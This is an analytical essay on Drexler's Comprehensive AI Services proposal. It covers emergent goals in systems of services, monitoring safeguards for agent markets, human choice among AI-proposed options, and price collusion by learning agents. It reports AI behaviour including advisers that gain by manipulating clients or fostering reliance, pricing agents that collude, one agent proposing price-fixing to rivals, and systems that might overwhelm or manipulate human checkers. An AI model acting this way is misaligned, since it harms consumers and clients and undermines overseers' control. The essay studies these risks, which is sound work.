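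Many tasks don't split cleanly into separate services. To write his essay on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it often and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas would pass that impression to a service for writing essays. Developers could let the parts learn their own ways of exchanging information, but then people wouldn't know what each part was doing. Ngo remarks that the lobes of a human brain would also count as services under such a loose definition. Many tasks also need the same mental abilities, so it may be more efficient to build those once, in a system that picks up new tasks quickly.

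When a task can be split among services, something has to combine their results. A coordinator that can handle any request needs broad knowledge of the world, and it may have to carry out complicated plans over very long periods. If the coordinator has a goal of its own, it can use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo expects companies to remove people who no longer improve on the AI's advice, which could leave the coordinator with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

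Drexler replies that coordination, like the development of new services, splits into bounded tasks. He thinks unified agents seem simpler only because people imagine their workings as hidden. His best evidence is that institutions already complete enormous projects by dividing them into such tasks. For example, spacecraft reach the Moon even though no one person understands everything about the mission.

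The example of a space agency is a good answer to the claim that large tasks can't be split. But the agency plainly has a goal, even though most of its employees are only designing valves or checking invoices. Dividing the labour doesn't prevent that, though it does let people choose the agency's goal and change it later, which is what Drexler cares about.

Shah expects systems assembled from parts to come first, and integrated systems to replace them gradually once there is enough data and computing power. He treats whether an integrated system would have long-term goals as a separate question. He finds it reasonable to expect that a system specialised for a bounded task won't search widely for long-term plans, but he still worries that training might produce a part that does.

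The writer Gwern Branwen argues that even systems built as tools tend to turn into agents. A tool gives advice and waits for a person to act on it, so a competitor whose AI acts directly will be faster. Agents can also become more capable, since a system that chooses which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to think gets more from the same resources. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an essay by an admirer, acknowledges that Drexler says little about when people would want agents even if powerful alternatives existed. The personal agents now on sale suggest that people want them quite often. Drexler can still reply that most of what these agents do is carry out organised tasks rather than freely pursue an open-ended goal, and so far that fairly describes work such as booking a yoga class.

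### Selection without a coordinator

If a coordinator has the goal, then one of the services has it, and people know which service to examine. Selection could produce something like a goal without a coordinator. For this to happen, services must differ, some of the differences must affect how widely people use a service or how long they keep it, and developers must base new versions on the successful ones. Features that help services spread and persist will then become more common, whether or not any client wants them.

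Suppose two assistants are equally good and start with 1,000 clients each. One loses 5% of its clients every month. The other loses 3%, because it happens to store their files in a format that is awkward to move. After three years, the first has 158 of its clients left and the second has 334. A developer who copies the more successful design will copy the file format too, perhaps without knowing that it made the difference. After many rounds of copying, assistants in general become hard to leave, although none of them had the goal of keeping clients.

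Drexler accepted in 2019 that something like this would happen. He borrowed the word "tropism", which biologists use for the way plants grow towards light, and he went through the intermediate goals that Bostrom attributes to powerful agents to show how each arises from local incentives:

- Services avoid the scrapheap by being useful and by not disrupting their own operation, which looks like self-preservation.
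- Security services protect other software from tampering, which looks like an agent guarding its goals.
- Research services improve AI and other technology because competitors pay for improvements.
- Services acquire resources by selling something of value, or by theft and fraud.

The global economy already does all these things, but Drexler denies that this amounts to a will. In his view, people may call an economy or an ecosystem wilful as a figure of speech, but they are wrong to conclude that it plans ahead like a person. He also thinks it is circular to argue that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent in order to pursue these goals better, since only something that was already an agent would act for that reason.

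He is right that the difference matters. An agent that expects someone to switch it off can prepare, whereas selection can only favour whatever has already survived, so people who look ahead should be able to counter it. But selection can reduce human steering without foresight. If assistants have become hard to leave, people find it harder to change course, even if nobody planned it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses the term "agent-agnostic" for processes that tend to run their course whichever people, firms or machines carry out the steps.

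Drexler's recent essay is more reassuring on this point than his report. He writes that developers optimise AI models to perform tasks, not to persist, whereas evolution made survival a precondition for everything else. This fairly describes how companies train a model, but it leaves out what happens afterwards, when customers keep some products and drop others and companies decide which to develop further. Yet Drexler's own 2019 warning about unplanned agents rested on the fact that evolution had produced powerful agents from simpler systems.

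### Blocking one path

Since any behaviour fits some goal, it would help to have a practical test. A simple one is to block the path by which a system reaches some result and see whether it reaches the same result another way. If $Y$ measures the result, the share of the loss that the system makes up is

$$r = \frac{Y_{\text{later}} - Y_{\text{blocked}}}{Y_{\text{before}} - Y_{\text{blocked}}},$$

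where $Y_{\text{blocked}}$ is the level just after the block. A value near 1 means that the system has found its way back, and a value near 0 means that it hasn't. One recovery proves little, because a building with two lifts also copes when one breaks down. Repeated recoveries from different and unfamiliar blocks are much stronger evidence.

A thermostat makes up for an open window by running the heating longer. If someone rewires it to cool the room instead, it keeps cooling for as long as the room is cold. It can correct for one kind of disturbance but has no other way to hold the temperature.

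Companies do far better on this test. When the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, tobacco companies moved their money to magazines, billboards and sponsorship. They would have done the same with different employees. A company therefore passes the test, but its managers and shareholders openly hold its goal.

A market can keep moving towards a result that voters have rejected, but only while enough buyers want it. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimate that after the United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920, drinking fell to roughly 30% of its earlier level and then climbed back to 60 or 70% within several years. That gives an $r$ of about a half. Each smuggler wanted money and each customer wanted a drink, but nobody had the goal of keeping the country supplied. The recovery would have stopped if customers had lost interest.

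A team of AI agents with a coordinator will usually get around obstacles too. If one agent loses access to a database, the coordinator sends the job to another, as the client would wish. To look for a goal that no agent has, researchers would need to vary more than the obstacles. They could remove agents, permissions and communication channels one at a time, checking that no engineer was making the repairs, and then change what the client asks for. A team that finds new ways to do what the client currently wants is doing its job, but if it keeps restoring a result that the client has stopped asking for and that appears in no agent's instructions, it has the kind of goal that would threaten human steering.

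*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a single language-model agent in a grid, varying the grid's size, the number of obstacles and the arrangement of goals. The agent did worse as the task got harder, but changes to the layout that didn't affect difficulty made little difference, as one would expect if it was heading for the goal. The study also found a rough map of the grid in the model's internal activity, and concluded that behaviour alone isn't enough to establish what an agent is pursuing. In a system of services, the equivalent of that internal activity is harder to examine because it may be spread over thousands of messages and several companies.

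The answer from any such test also depends on who runs it, because they have to decide which result to track and where the system ends, and a different choice could give a different answer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because it only expresses how well a formal model fits the system. This limit matters less for steering, because a result that keeps coming back after people try to prevent it is a problem for them whether or not it counts as a goal.

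### Experiments with groups of language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether groups of agents can work as a unit without talking to each other. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group or each other's guesses. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

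The game is difficult because agents that all react in the same way keep overshooting. If the target is 237 and ten agents each raise their guess by one, the total jumps from 230 to 240. If they all then lower their guess by one, it drops back to 230. Some agents have to change their guess while others keep theirs, and nobody can tell them which agents should change.

Riedl first ran 7,150 games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, varying the size of the group from 3 to 15 and the randomness of the agents' answers. Groups could solve the task, but each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. The main experiments used groups of ten and compared three sets of instructions. Some agents received only the rules. Others also received a persona with a name, occupation and personality traits. The rest received a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

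To measure coordination, Riedl looked for *synergy*, which is information that several things carry together but not separately. If a light is on exactly when two switches are in different positions, neither switch alone reveals anything about the light, but together they settle the matter. One of the measures was

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s contribution, and $I$ is the amount of information one quantity carries about another. A positive value means that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the separate contributions do when added up. Riedl then shuffled the data in ways that broke the links between agents, to check that the pattern didn't arise by chance.

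Synergy appeared under all three sets of instructions, but it reflected different behaviour in each. With the rules alone, the group's behaviour was coherent over time, but the agents did little to complement each other. Personas gave the agents stable differences. Only the groups whose agents were also told to think about one another combined stable roles with contributions that served the shared target. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes this last instruction as moving the group from a chaotic state to a stable one, and reports that performance improved only when the agents were both different from one another and aligned on the task.

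The experiment shows that a short instruction can make separate agents behave like a unit, with no coordinator and no messages between them. That weakens the idea that people could prevent joint behaviour just by cutting communication between services. But every agent had the group's goal from the start, so the experiment tested how well agents pursue a shared goal, not whether they acquire a new one. The control groups also show that synergy alone is poor evidence of a common purpose. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their method to networks of language-model agents to find out what goal, if any, a network appears to pursue. That would come closer to testing whether a system can have a goal that none of its services has, but their own results come from theory and simulated voters.

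### Monitoring the network

Tomašev and colleagues take the possibility seriously enough to propose safeguards now. They argue that AGI may first arise as a "patchwork" of agents that individually fall short of it. For instance, one agent might find news and company filings for a financial report, another extract the figures, and another write code to analyse the trends, while a coordinator combines the results. The group can do something that none of its members can. AGI could emerge this way suddenly if a better coordinator is introduced. It could also emerge without a central coordinator, if agents find each other through directories and buy the skills they lack.

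Because a patchwork of services has no release date, it can't be tested before release as a single model can. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do but their members can't, how fast new combinations produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information. These are signs of ability, but a highly able network might have no goal of its own. Selection could also push many ordinary services in one direction without any cluster standing out. Watching for emergent goals would therefore also require something like the blocked-path test.

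The proposed defence has four layers. The first is the design of the market in which agents trade. It would let agents reach the open internet and real financial systems only through monitored gateways, tie each agent to a legal owner, tax behaviour that burdens others, and halt activity automatically when it becomes erratic. The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, including a reliable way to stop it. The third is monitoring by people and automated systems, and the fourth is law, insurance and international coordination. The market layer also addresses pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating.

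Like Drexler's, this approach rests on the hope that visible transactions between agents are easier to govern than the hidden workings of one mind. It also partly addresses selection, because whoever sets the rules of a market influences which services survive in it. Tomašev and colleagues admit that safer agents may be slower and more expensive and so lose out to careless ones, and they suggest certificates that would let safe agents charge more. But agents are valuable because they affect the real world, and every gateway that lets them do so weakens the barrier around the market. People could check important actions at the gateways, though Tomašev and colleagues concede that a capable enough system might manipulate the people checking or send them more than they could check.

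## Human decisions made from options that AI proposes

Someone has to decide what a system of services should do, even if the system has no goal of its own. Drexler expects people to keep the most important decisions for themselves and to use AI to prepare those decisions. His argument relies on the difference between *tactical* decisions (fast choices made while carrying out a plan) and *strategic* decisions (slower choices of aims and plans).

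### Strategy and tactics

Tactical success often depends on speed. A human trader can't keep up with a program that buys and sells in thousandths of a second, and a human operator may be too slow to launch a defensive missile. Drexler accepts that firms and armies will let AI make such decisions, because those that refuse may lose to rivals that do.

A strategic plan guides action for months or years, so its quality usually matters more than whether a board settles it this morning or next week. People can get that quality without giving up the decision. Drexler argues that an AI system able to make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options and let a person choose.

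Strategies that people choose slowly can still allow for fast reactions. American nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades, provides for a massive counterstrike at short notice. If an emergency fell outside every plan, a leader could instinctively pick from a menu of good options. Drexler expects that few emergencies will be too fast even for this, especially once leaders have had superhuman help with their planning. Handing AI decisions at higher and higher levels would therefore bring shrinking benefits and a growing risk of choices that people don't want. He concludes that senior leaders will keep their authority unless more powerful people remove them.

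This is convincing for decisions that people recognise as strategic, but many small tactical decisions can add up to a strategy. Suppose a supermarket chain lets one AI service adjust prices within limits and another choose suppliers. Each change is small and sensible. Two years later the chain has become a discounter with few local suppliers, although its board never discussed whether it should. Regular reviews of the company's direction would help, but the board would probably base them on reports from AI services.

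### Advice that people are free to reject

People who choose from a menu need honest descriptions of the options. Suppose developers reward an adviser for what happens to its client. If $p$ is the probability that the client follows a plan, $V_1$ the value of the result if they do, and $V_0$ the value if they don't, the adviser's expected score is

$$p V_1 + (1-p) V_0.$$

With $p=0.5$, $V_1=100$ and $V_0=60$, the score is 80. If the adviser improves the plan so that $V_1$ rises to 110, the score rises to 85. If it instead exaggerates the merits of the original plan until $p$ reaches 0.9, the score rises to 96, so the adviser gains more by exaggerating than by improving the plan.

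Drexler's solution is to optimise advice only for $V_1$, the result if the client follows it. The probability $p$ then no longer affects the objective, so manipulating the client doesn't improve the adviser's score. Such a system could discard any plan that another beats on every count, then present the rest with their expected costs, benefits and risks for the client to weigh.

Developers would have to measure $V_1$ carefully. If they averaged the results of clients who followed the advice, an adviser could still gain by influencing which clients followed it. A medical adviser that recommends an operation would have a better record if it frightened off frail patients. Randomised trials can solve this problem for common operations, but nobody can run one on the merger of two particular companies.

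Drexler also concedes that the market may not reward honest advisers. If developers compete for users and measure success by demand, the most appealing advice will win. That advice will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. Without effective counter-pressure, he expects that competition will often favour systems that strongly manipulate people's choices.

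Oberman's model of an adviser that seeks approval shows how this incentive can depend on the length of a relationship. In the worked example, where it pays to build up reliance in a session of sixteen rounds but not fifteen, a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and costs the adviser 0.1 points of approval. It also raises the person's reliance by 0.01, which earns the adviser 0.01 extra points in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. In a fifteen-round session, the extra approval from an opening message of this kind is worth

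$$0.01\,(0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{14}) \approx 0.097,$$

which is just below the cost. A sixteenth round raises it to about 0.102, and building reliance becomes profitable.

Requiring a person to approve each piece of advice doesn't remove this incentive, because the adviser is trying to get more of its advice approved. Oberman finds that wiping the adviser's memory often enough does remove it, and that a fixed cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose from then on. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already taken. Both would also be awkward for a board. For example, a strategic adviser that can't remember last year's plan is much less useful.

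### How much choice a menu leaves

Choosing from a list of options that AI proposes limits what people can decide, even if the list is honest. A choice among four options conveys at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information, so a company's board that makes 20 such choices a day contributes at most 40 bits. If AI services decide 5,000 yes-or-no questions that day without the board seeing them, the board makes less than 1% of the company's choices by this measure.

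The true figure is lower if the board is predictable. Suppose it takes the first option 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Each menu then conveys

$$-\left(0.85\log_2 0.85 + 3 \times 0.05\log_2 0.05\right) \approx 0.85$$

bits, or about 17 a day. The service also has a lot of discretion in choosing what to show. If 256 plans are worth considering, because none of them beats another on every count, a free choice among them would take 8 bits. A menu of four leaves 2 of those bits to the board and 6 to the service.

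Bits measure how many alternatives a choice rules out, but not how much the choice matters. A single yes-or-no decision can close a factory, while a thousand others may only settle the layout of invoices. Chief executives have always left most decisions to their staff and still been seen as running the company. But their staff were also people, so humans made all of the decisions.

Humans can also set the criteria a service uses to choose which options to offer. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries roughly one bit per letter. A 300-word brief has about 1,500 letters, so it could convey roughly 1,500 bits, far more than a day of choosing among options. The brief could also affect the thousands of matters that the board never sees.

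Drexler distinguishes human participation in AI research from guidance and monitoring. Participants work inside the process and may slow it down. People can also guide research by setting objectives and assessing results, and monitor it for problems that call for intervention. They can do both from outside without delaying the work. Drexler says applications that directly affect the world raise different concerns, but his account of engineering design also gives people a large role. Services would ask clients what they want, drop options that people would clearly reject, and report risks to users and regulators. He regards this oversight as part of good design, because a design is meant to satisfy people.

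This is a good reply to the arithmetic as long as the criteria affect the menus. A board might ask for lower costs without harm to customers, which leaves the service to decide whether longer waiting times count as harm. Directors can test their influence by changing the brief and checking whether the menu changes. They can also ask to see rejected options or get a second menu from a rival service. The 40-bit figure greatly understates the influence of a board that does these things, but a board that also lets the service write the brief has much less influence.

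### The redundant chief executive

People may not keep the role of choosing among the options that AI proposes. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo predicts that companies will remove people who no longer improve on the AI's work, and he gives the chief executive as his example. Drexler accepts this danger, and it fits the exception in his own argument, since shareholders have more power than a chief executive and can decide that they no longer need one.

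Saving a salary is a weak reason for a company to drop an executive. If the company has sales of $20 billion and the executive costs $15 million, it would save less than 0.1% of sales. Shareholders would have a better reason if the executive kept replacing good AI decisions with worse ones.

Experiments suggest that people have trouble telling good AI advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the use of AI advice, calls it *over-reliance* when people accept incorrect advice and *under-reliance* when they reject correct advice. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. Even if every override of incorrect advice had led to the right answer, participants would have scored 11.1 percentage points higher by always following the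 AI. Changing how the advice was presented affected how often participants followed it, but did not detectably improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

That result applies to tasks with correct answers. AI advice on strategy has been weaker, at least in the tests that *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reviews. Leading models could write coherent business strategies but had trouble adapting to change, responding to competitors and finding a distinctive position. The tests predate the models of late 2026, and models have been improving quickly, so these results give little reason to expect executives to keep an advantage for long.

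A better reason to keep a person is that someone has to choose the aims. A hospital, for example, has to weigh shorter waiting lists against better care for the dying, and forecasts can't determine how much each should count. But if shareholders want only profit, and can measure it, an executive whose judgement is worse than the AI's adds little. Ngo's argument is therefore strongest for organisations with one measurable aim, especially if rivals have already removed their own executives, and weaker where people disagree about aims and expect a person to answer for the choice.

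### Judgement in unfamiliar situations

Drexler's argument also assumes that people can judge the options well. The computer engineer Wei Dai questions this in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* by comparing people with machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike those in their training ("distributional shift") or inputs designed to fool them ("adversarial examples"). Dai sees no reason to think human values are free of similar weaknesses, and he argues that even an aligned AI could corrupt them unintentionally. A passage quoted in the wiki entry *Human safety problem* compares a human to a badly designed AI that has passed tests only "for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

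Suppose AI services offered parents a choice of temperaments for their children, with accurate forecasts of how each child would turn out. Parents' intuitions about what makes a good child developed when nobody could choose, so they might be a poor guide. A service that searched millions of options for the ones parents liked best might also find options that exploited their blind spots, without any intention to manipulate them. Parents would get what they asked for, but their approval would be weak evidence that they had chosen well.

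Dai concludes that an aligned AI could speed up progress in a bad direction compared with a world without AI. He sees moral and philosophical reflection as a safeguard, but a commenter on his post argued that reflection leads people astray and gut feelings stop them. For example, people may recoil from mass killing even when a grand theory of society would justify it. If the commenter is right, Drexler's leader who picks from a menu of options by instinct may be safer than one who deliberates with an eloquent adviser. But instincts also come from familiar situations, so they could fail in unfamiliar ones.

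Shah suggested that services could help by warning people how disruptive a technology might be, how unsettled their values are, or which future choices a plan would close off. Dai replied that developers would have few past examples to train such a service on, and that lessons from old technologies might not apply to new ones. Shah admitted he couldn't say how to build one. People can also take their time, because a strategic decision, in Drexler's sense, can usually wait while they try something on a small scale and find out what they think of it. Dai's objection is most serious where AI produces new situations faster than people can run such trials.

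### Experiments on following AI advice

Several recent experiments test how much people think for themselves when AI offers an answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants, who took an adapted version of a test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

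Participants became more accurate when the AI's advice was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that they accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. Time pressure and rewards changed the scores, but the pattern remained. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, and they found that people who trusted AI more surrendered more. Wharton Executive Education (2026) considers the findings important for anyone who manages people, though a short puzzle with one right answer is more like a tactical decision than a strategic one.

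For strategy, it matters more whether people can still reject all the options because they don't know enough to choose. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested something close to this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and the AI nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

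In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. In a later experiment, some participants saw a reminder before every question that they would gain money for a right answer and lose it for a wrong one. With the reminder, those who had AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, still far less than the 41% rate among people who faced the same stakes without AI. When the AI's advice appeared automatically and no money was at stake, participants declined only 1% of the time.

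Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the AI would fail, so their results don't show how much harm typical advice does. The results do suggest that a board may find it harder to reject every option when it is shown four polished ones. Small payments are a poor stand-in for the consequences of a merger, but they improved accuracy among people with AI, which is some reason to hope that high stakes make people more careful.

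Retirement saving is closer to a strategic choice, because it is slow, involves trade-offs and has no single right answer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each participant then saw either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation and could revise their choice. On average, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the groups' final portfolios.

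Four in five participants revised their portfolios. Nearly all of these moved towards the recommendation, but they made only about half of the suggested change. A short explanation of the advice had no detectable effect. Participants were far from deferring completely to the AI, and making their own plan before seeing its recommendation may have helped. A board could also make its own plan first. However, the advice changed how much risk participants took without detectably improving their return for that risk. The two recommendations came from different OpenAI models given the same information, so a saver's choice of AI adviser could affect their retirement even if they followed only part of the advice.

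Experienced managers can also make worse predictions after taking AI advice. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast chipmaker Nvidia's share price. Some then consulted ChatGPT, and others talked to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Discussion with peers made forecasts more cautious and more accurate. One share price is a narrow test, and newer models may give better advice. But the comparison suggests that a board should discuss a decision among its members as well as with its AI adviser.

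### Advice in conversations and at work

Experiments can't show how often people hand over important decisions in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used AI to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on personal values. On a four-level scale, the AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

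Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the AI's words unchanged. A few later regretted it and said the messages hadn't sounded like them.

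Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. Their figures are also averages over all uses of Claude, about 40% of which were software development. The breakdown by subject is more informative about strategic choice, because it shows the problem concentrated in conversations where people decide how to live. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more positively than average. That supports Drexler's concern about seductive advice, though it could also mean that some people like to defer.

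The clearest change at work so far is in who carries out tasks. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on an MIT study of more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where companies used generative AI, employees increasingly supervised work they had previously done themselves. For example, some customer service staff now oversee a bot's conversations with customers. The study found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required, and companies varied widely in how they used the technology.

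Most of this is tactical work, and managers still decided where to use AI, as Drexler would expect. Some organisations came closer to strategic use by having AI predict what experts from different departments would say about a document or an idea, based on the experts' previous work. This saves a round of meetings, but fewer people help to shape the options before a manager chooses between them. An expert who has changed their mind since their last report may have no chance to say so.

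Armstrong and Shah also found that supervising AI can be skilled work or a tedious routine of checking its output. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in an August 2026 position paper that the routine kind may weaken human control, because people who receive many requests to approve an AI agent's actions may pay less attention to each one (reported in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, 2026). A board that has to approve 20 menus a day would be vulnerable to this. If it delegated the routine ones under clear criteria and kept two or three a month for itself, it would have time to ask what the service had left out.

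## Harmful results from interactions between AI services

A company's board can supervise its AI services well and still contribute to a result that no board chose, because those services interact with other companies' services. Pricing programs can settle on high prices without any agreement, automatic reactions can trigger each other faster than people can follow, and services built on similar models can fail together. All of this can happen even if no service is harmful and the system as a whole has no emergent goal.

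In 2025 Lewis Hammond and colleagues surveyed such problems in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), they distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share an aim but fail to work together, and they collude when they cooperate in ways that people don't want. Price collusion has the longest record of experiments.

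### How two sellers learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates sellers that set prices using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous round. It chooses at random at first and experiments less over time. The programs can't communicate, and they start with no information about demand. In the main simulation, the product costs 1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both sellers would charge about 1.92.

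The programs usually settled between those two prices. With two sellers, profits ended up 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on how the programs learned and experimented. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

A version with only two prices, 1.78 and 1.54, shows how this can happen. Under the demand formula in the simulation, a seller's profit per round for every 100 potential customers is:

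| | Rival charges 1.78 | Rival charges 1.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.78 | 32.3 | 19.4 |
| Seller charges 1.54 | 35.0 | 25.0 |

If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 32.3, and either could earn 35.0 for one round by cutting its price. But a rival that expects the low price to continue does better by cutting its price too, earning 25.0 instead of 19.4. Both sellers then earn less than they did at 1.78.

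The program discovers this by adjusting its estimate $Q$ each time it tries a price:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = 0.85\,Q_{\text{old}} + 0.15\,(\pi + 0.95\,V).$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit in that round and $V$ is the program's best estimate for the situation that follows. Suppose that, when both sellers have just charged 1.78, the program's estimate is 600 for keeping that price and 610 for cutting it. Suppose also that it values the price war after a cut at 580. If it keeps its price and the rival does the same, the first estimate rises to

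$$0.85 \times 600 + 0.15\,(32.3 + 0.95 \times 610) \approx 601.8.$$

If it cuts, the second estimate falls to

$$0.85 \times 610 + 0.15\,(35.0 + 0.95 \times 580) \approx 606.4.$$

If each of these happens three times and the value of the price war stays the same, the estimate for 1.78 becomes the higher one, and the program stops cutting its price except when it experiments. Its rival can learn to do the same. Two sellers stuck at 1.54 can also move up to 1.78, because random experiments will sometimes lead both to charge that price in the same round.

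Calvano and colleagues tested for this by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round after learning had finished. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller typically responded by charging about 1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. They concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

### Whether the programs are really colluding

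A program might also keep its price high because it has never learned that cutting it would be profitable. In the example, a seller that stopped experimenting while its estimate for a price of 1.54 was too low would stay at 1.78 even if its rival would never retaliate. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), economists call collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain it and "spurious" if the programs have merely failed to find the profitable cut.

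Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the simulation with 1,024 pairs of sellers and got the same high prices and the same response to a price cut. But when they forced a seller to raise its price instead, the rival also responded with a lower price in 960 of the pairs. They then calculated each seller's most profitable plan against its rival's fixed strategy. A single cut rarely increased profits, but the best plan increased them by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study, the gain was still 10.4%. On this evidence, the punishment deters only crude price cuts, and prices stay high largely because the programs never try better ones.

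They also paired sellers from different simulations and switched learning off. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. When Calvano and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with learning left on, profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, then partly recovered as the new pairs learned. Breaking up pairs of programs might therefore lower prices only temporarily.

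*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that sellers can also reach high prices by repeatedly fitting a wrong model of demand and charging the price it recommends. For instance, if a pricing program ignores its rivals while their prices rise along with its own, it will underestimate how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone. Buyers pay the same high price whether it results from threats between sellers or from this kind of error, but regulators who look for threats may find none.

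Other learning methods often lead to competitive prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard methods in a market where the cheaper of two identical products gets all the sales. When they excluded one method that often kept prices high, 20 of the 21 pairings of the remaining methods ended close to the competitive price after ten million rounds. Such programs therefore don't inevitably collude, and the original result depends on the market and how the sellers learn.

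### Sellers that use language models

Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, so a real company might go bankrupt before its program had learned anything. Language models remove that obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of both sellers in a market like Calvano's and told each agent to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion, and the agents could see each other's prices but not exchange messages. Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79.

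Small differences in the instructions had large effects on prices. Agents whose instructions repeated the importance of profit charged more than agents told that lower prices usually sell more. Fish and colleagues also replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and those agents then set higher prices. This is better evidence that the notes affected prices than the agents' own explanations would be, because the researchers changed the notes and left the market history as it was.

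These experiments mostly match similar agents against each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. Three patient agents kept prices 36% above the competitive level, but five kept them only 3% above it. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

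How a company uses a model also affects prices. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that set a price every round and had a full record of rivals' prices could keep prices high even when the products were identical. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing plan every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could easily miss this difference.

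Language models can also explicitly propose fixing prices, which would be closer to an ordinary cartel. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes an Andon Labs test in which Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to rival agents and later wrote that its "pricing coordination worked". It is harder to say that this agent worked as intended, unless its owner accepted price-fixing.

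### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred its use from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. They tracked how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain the method in an article of the same title.

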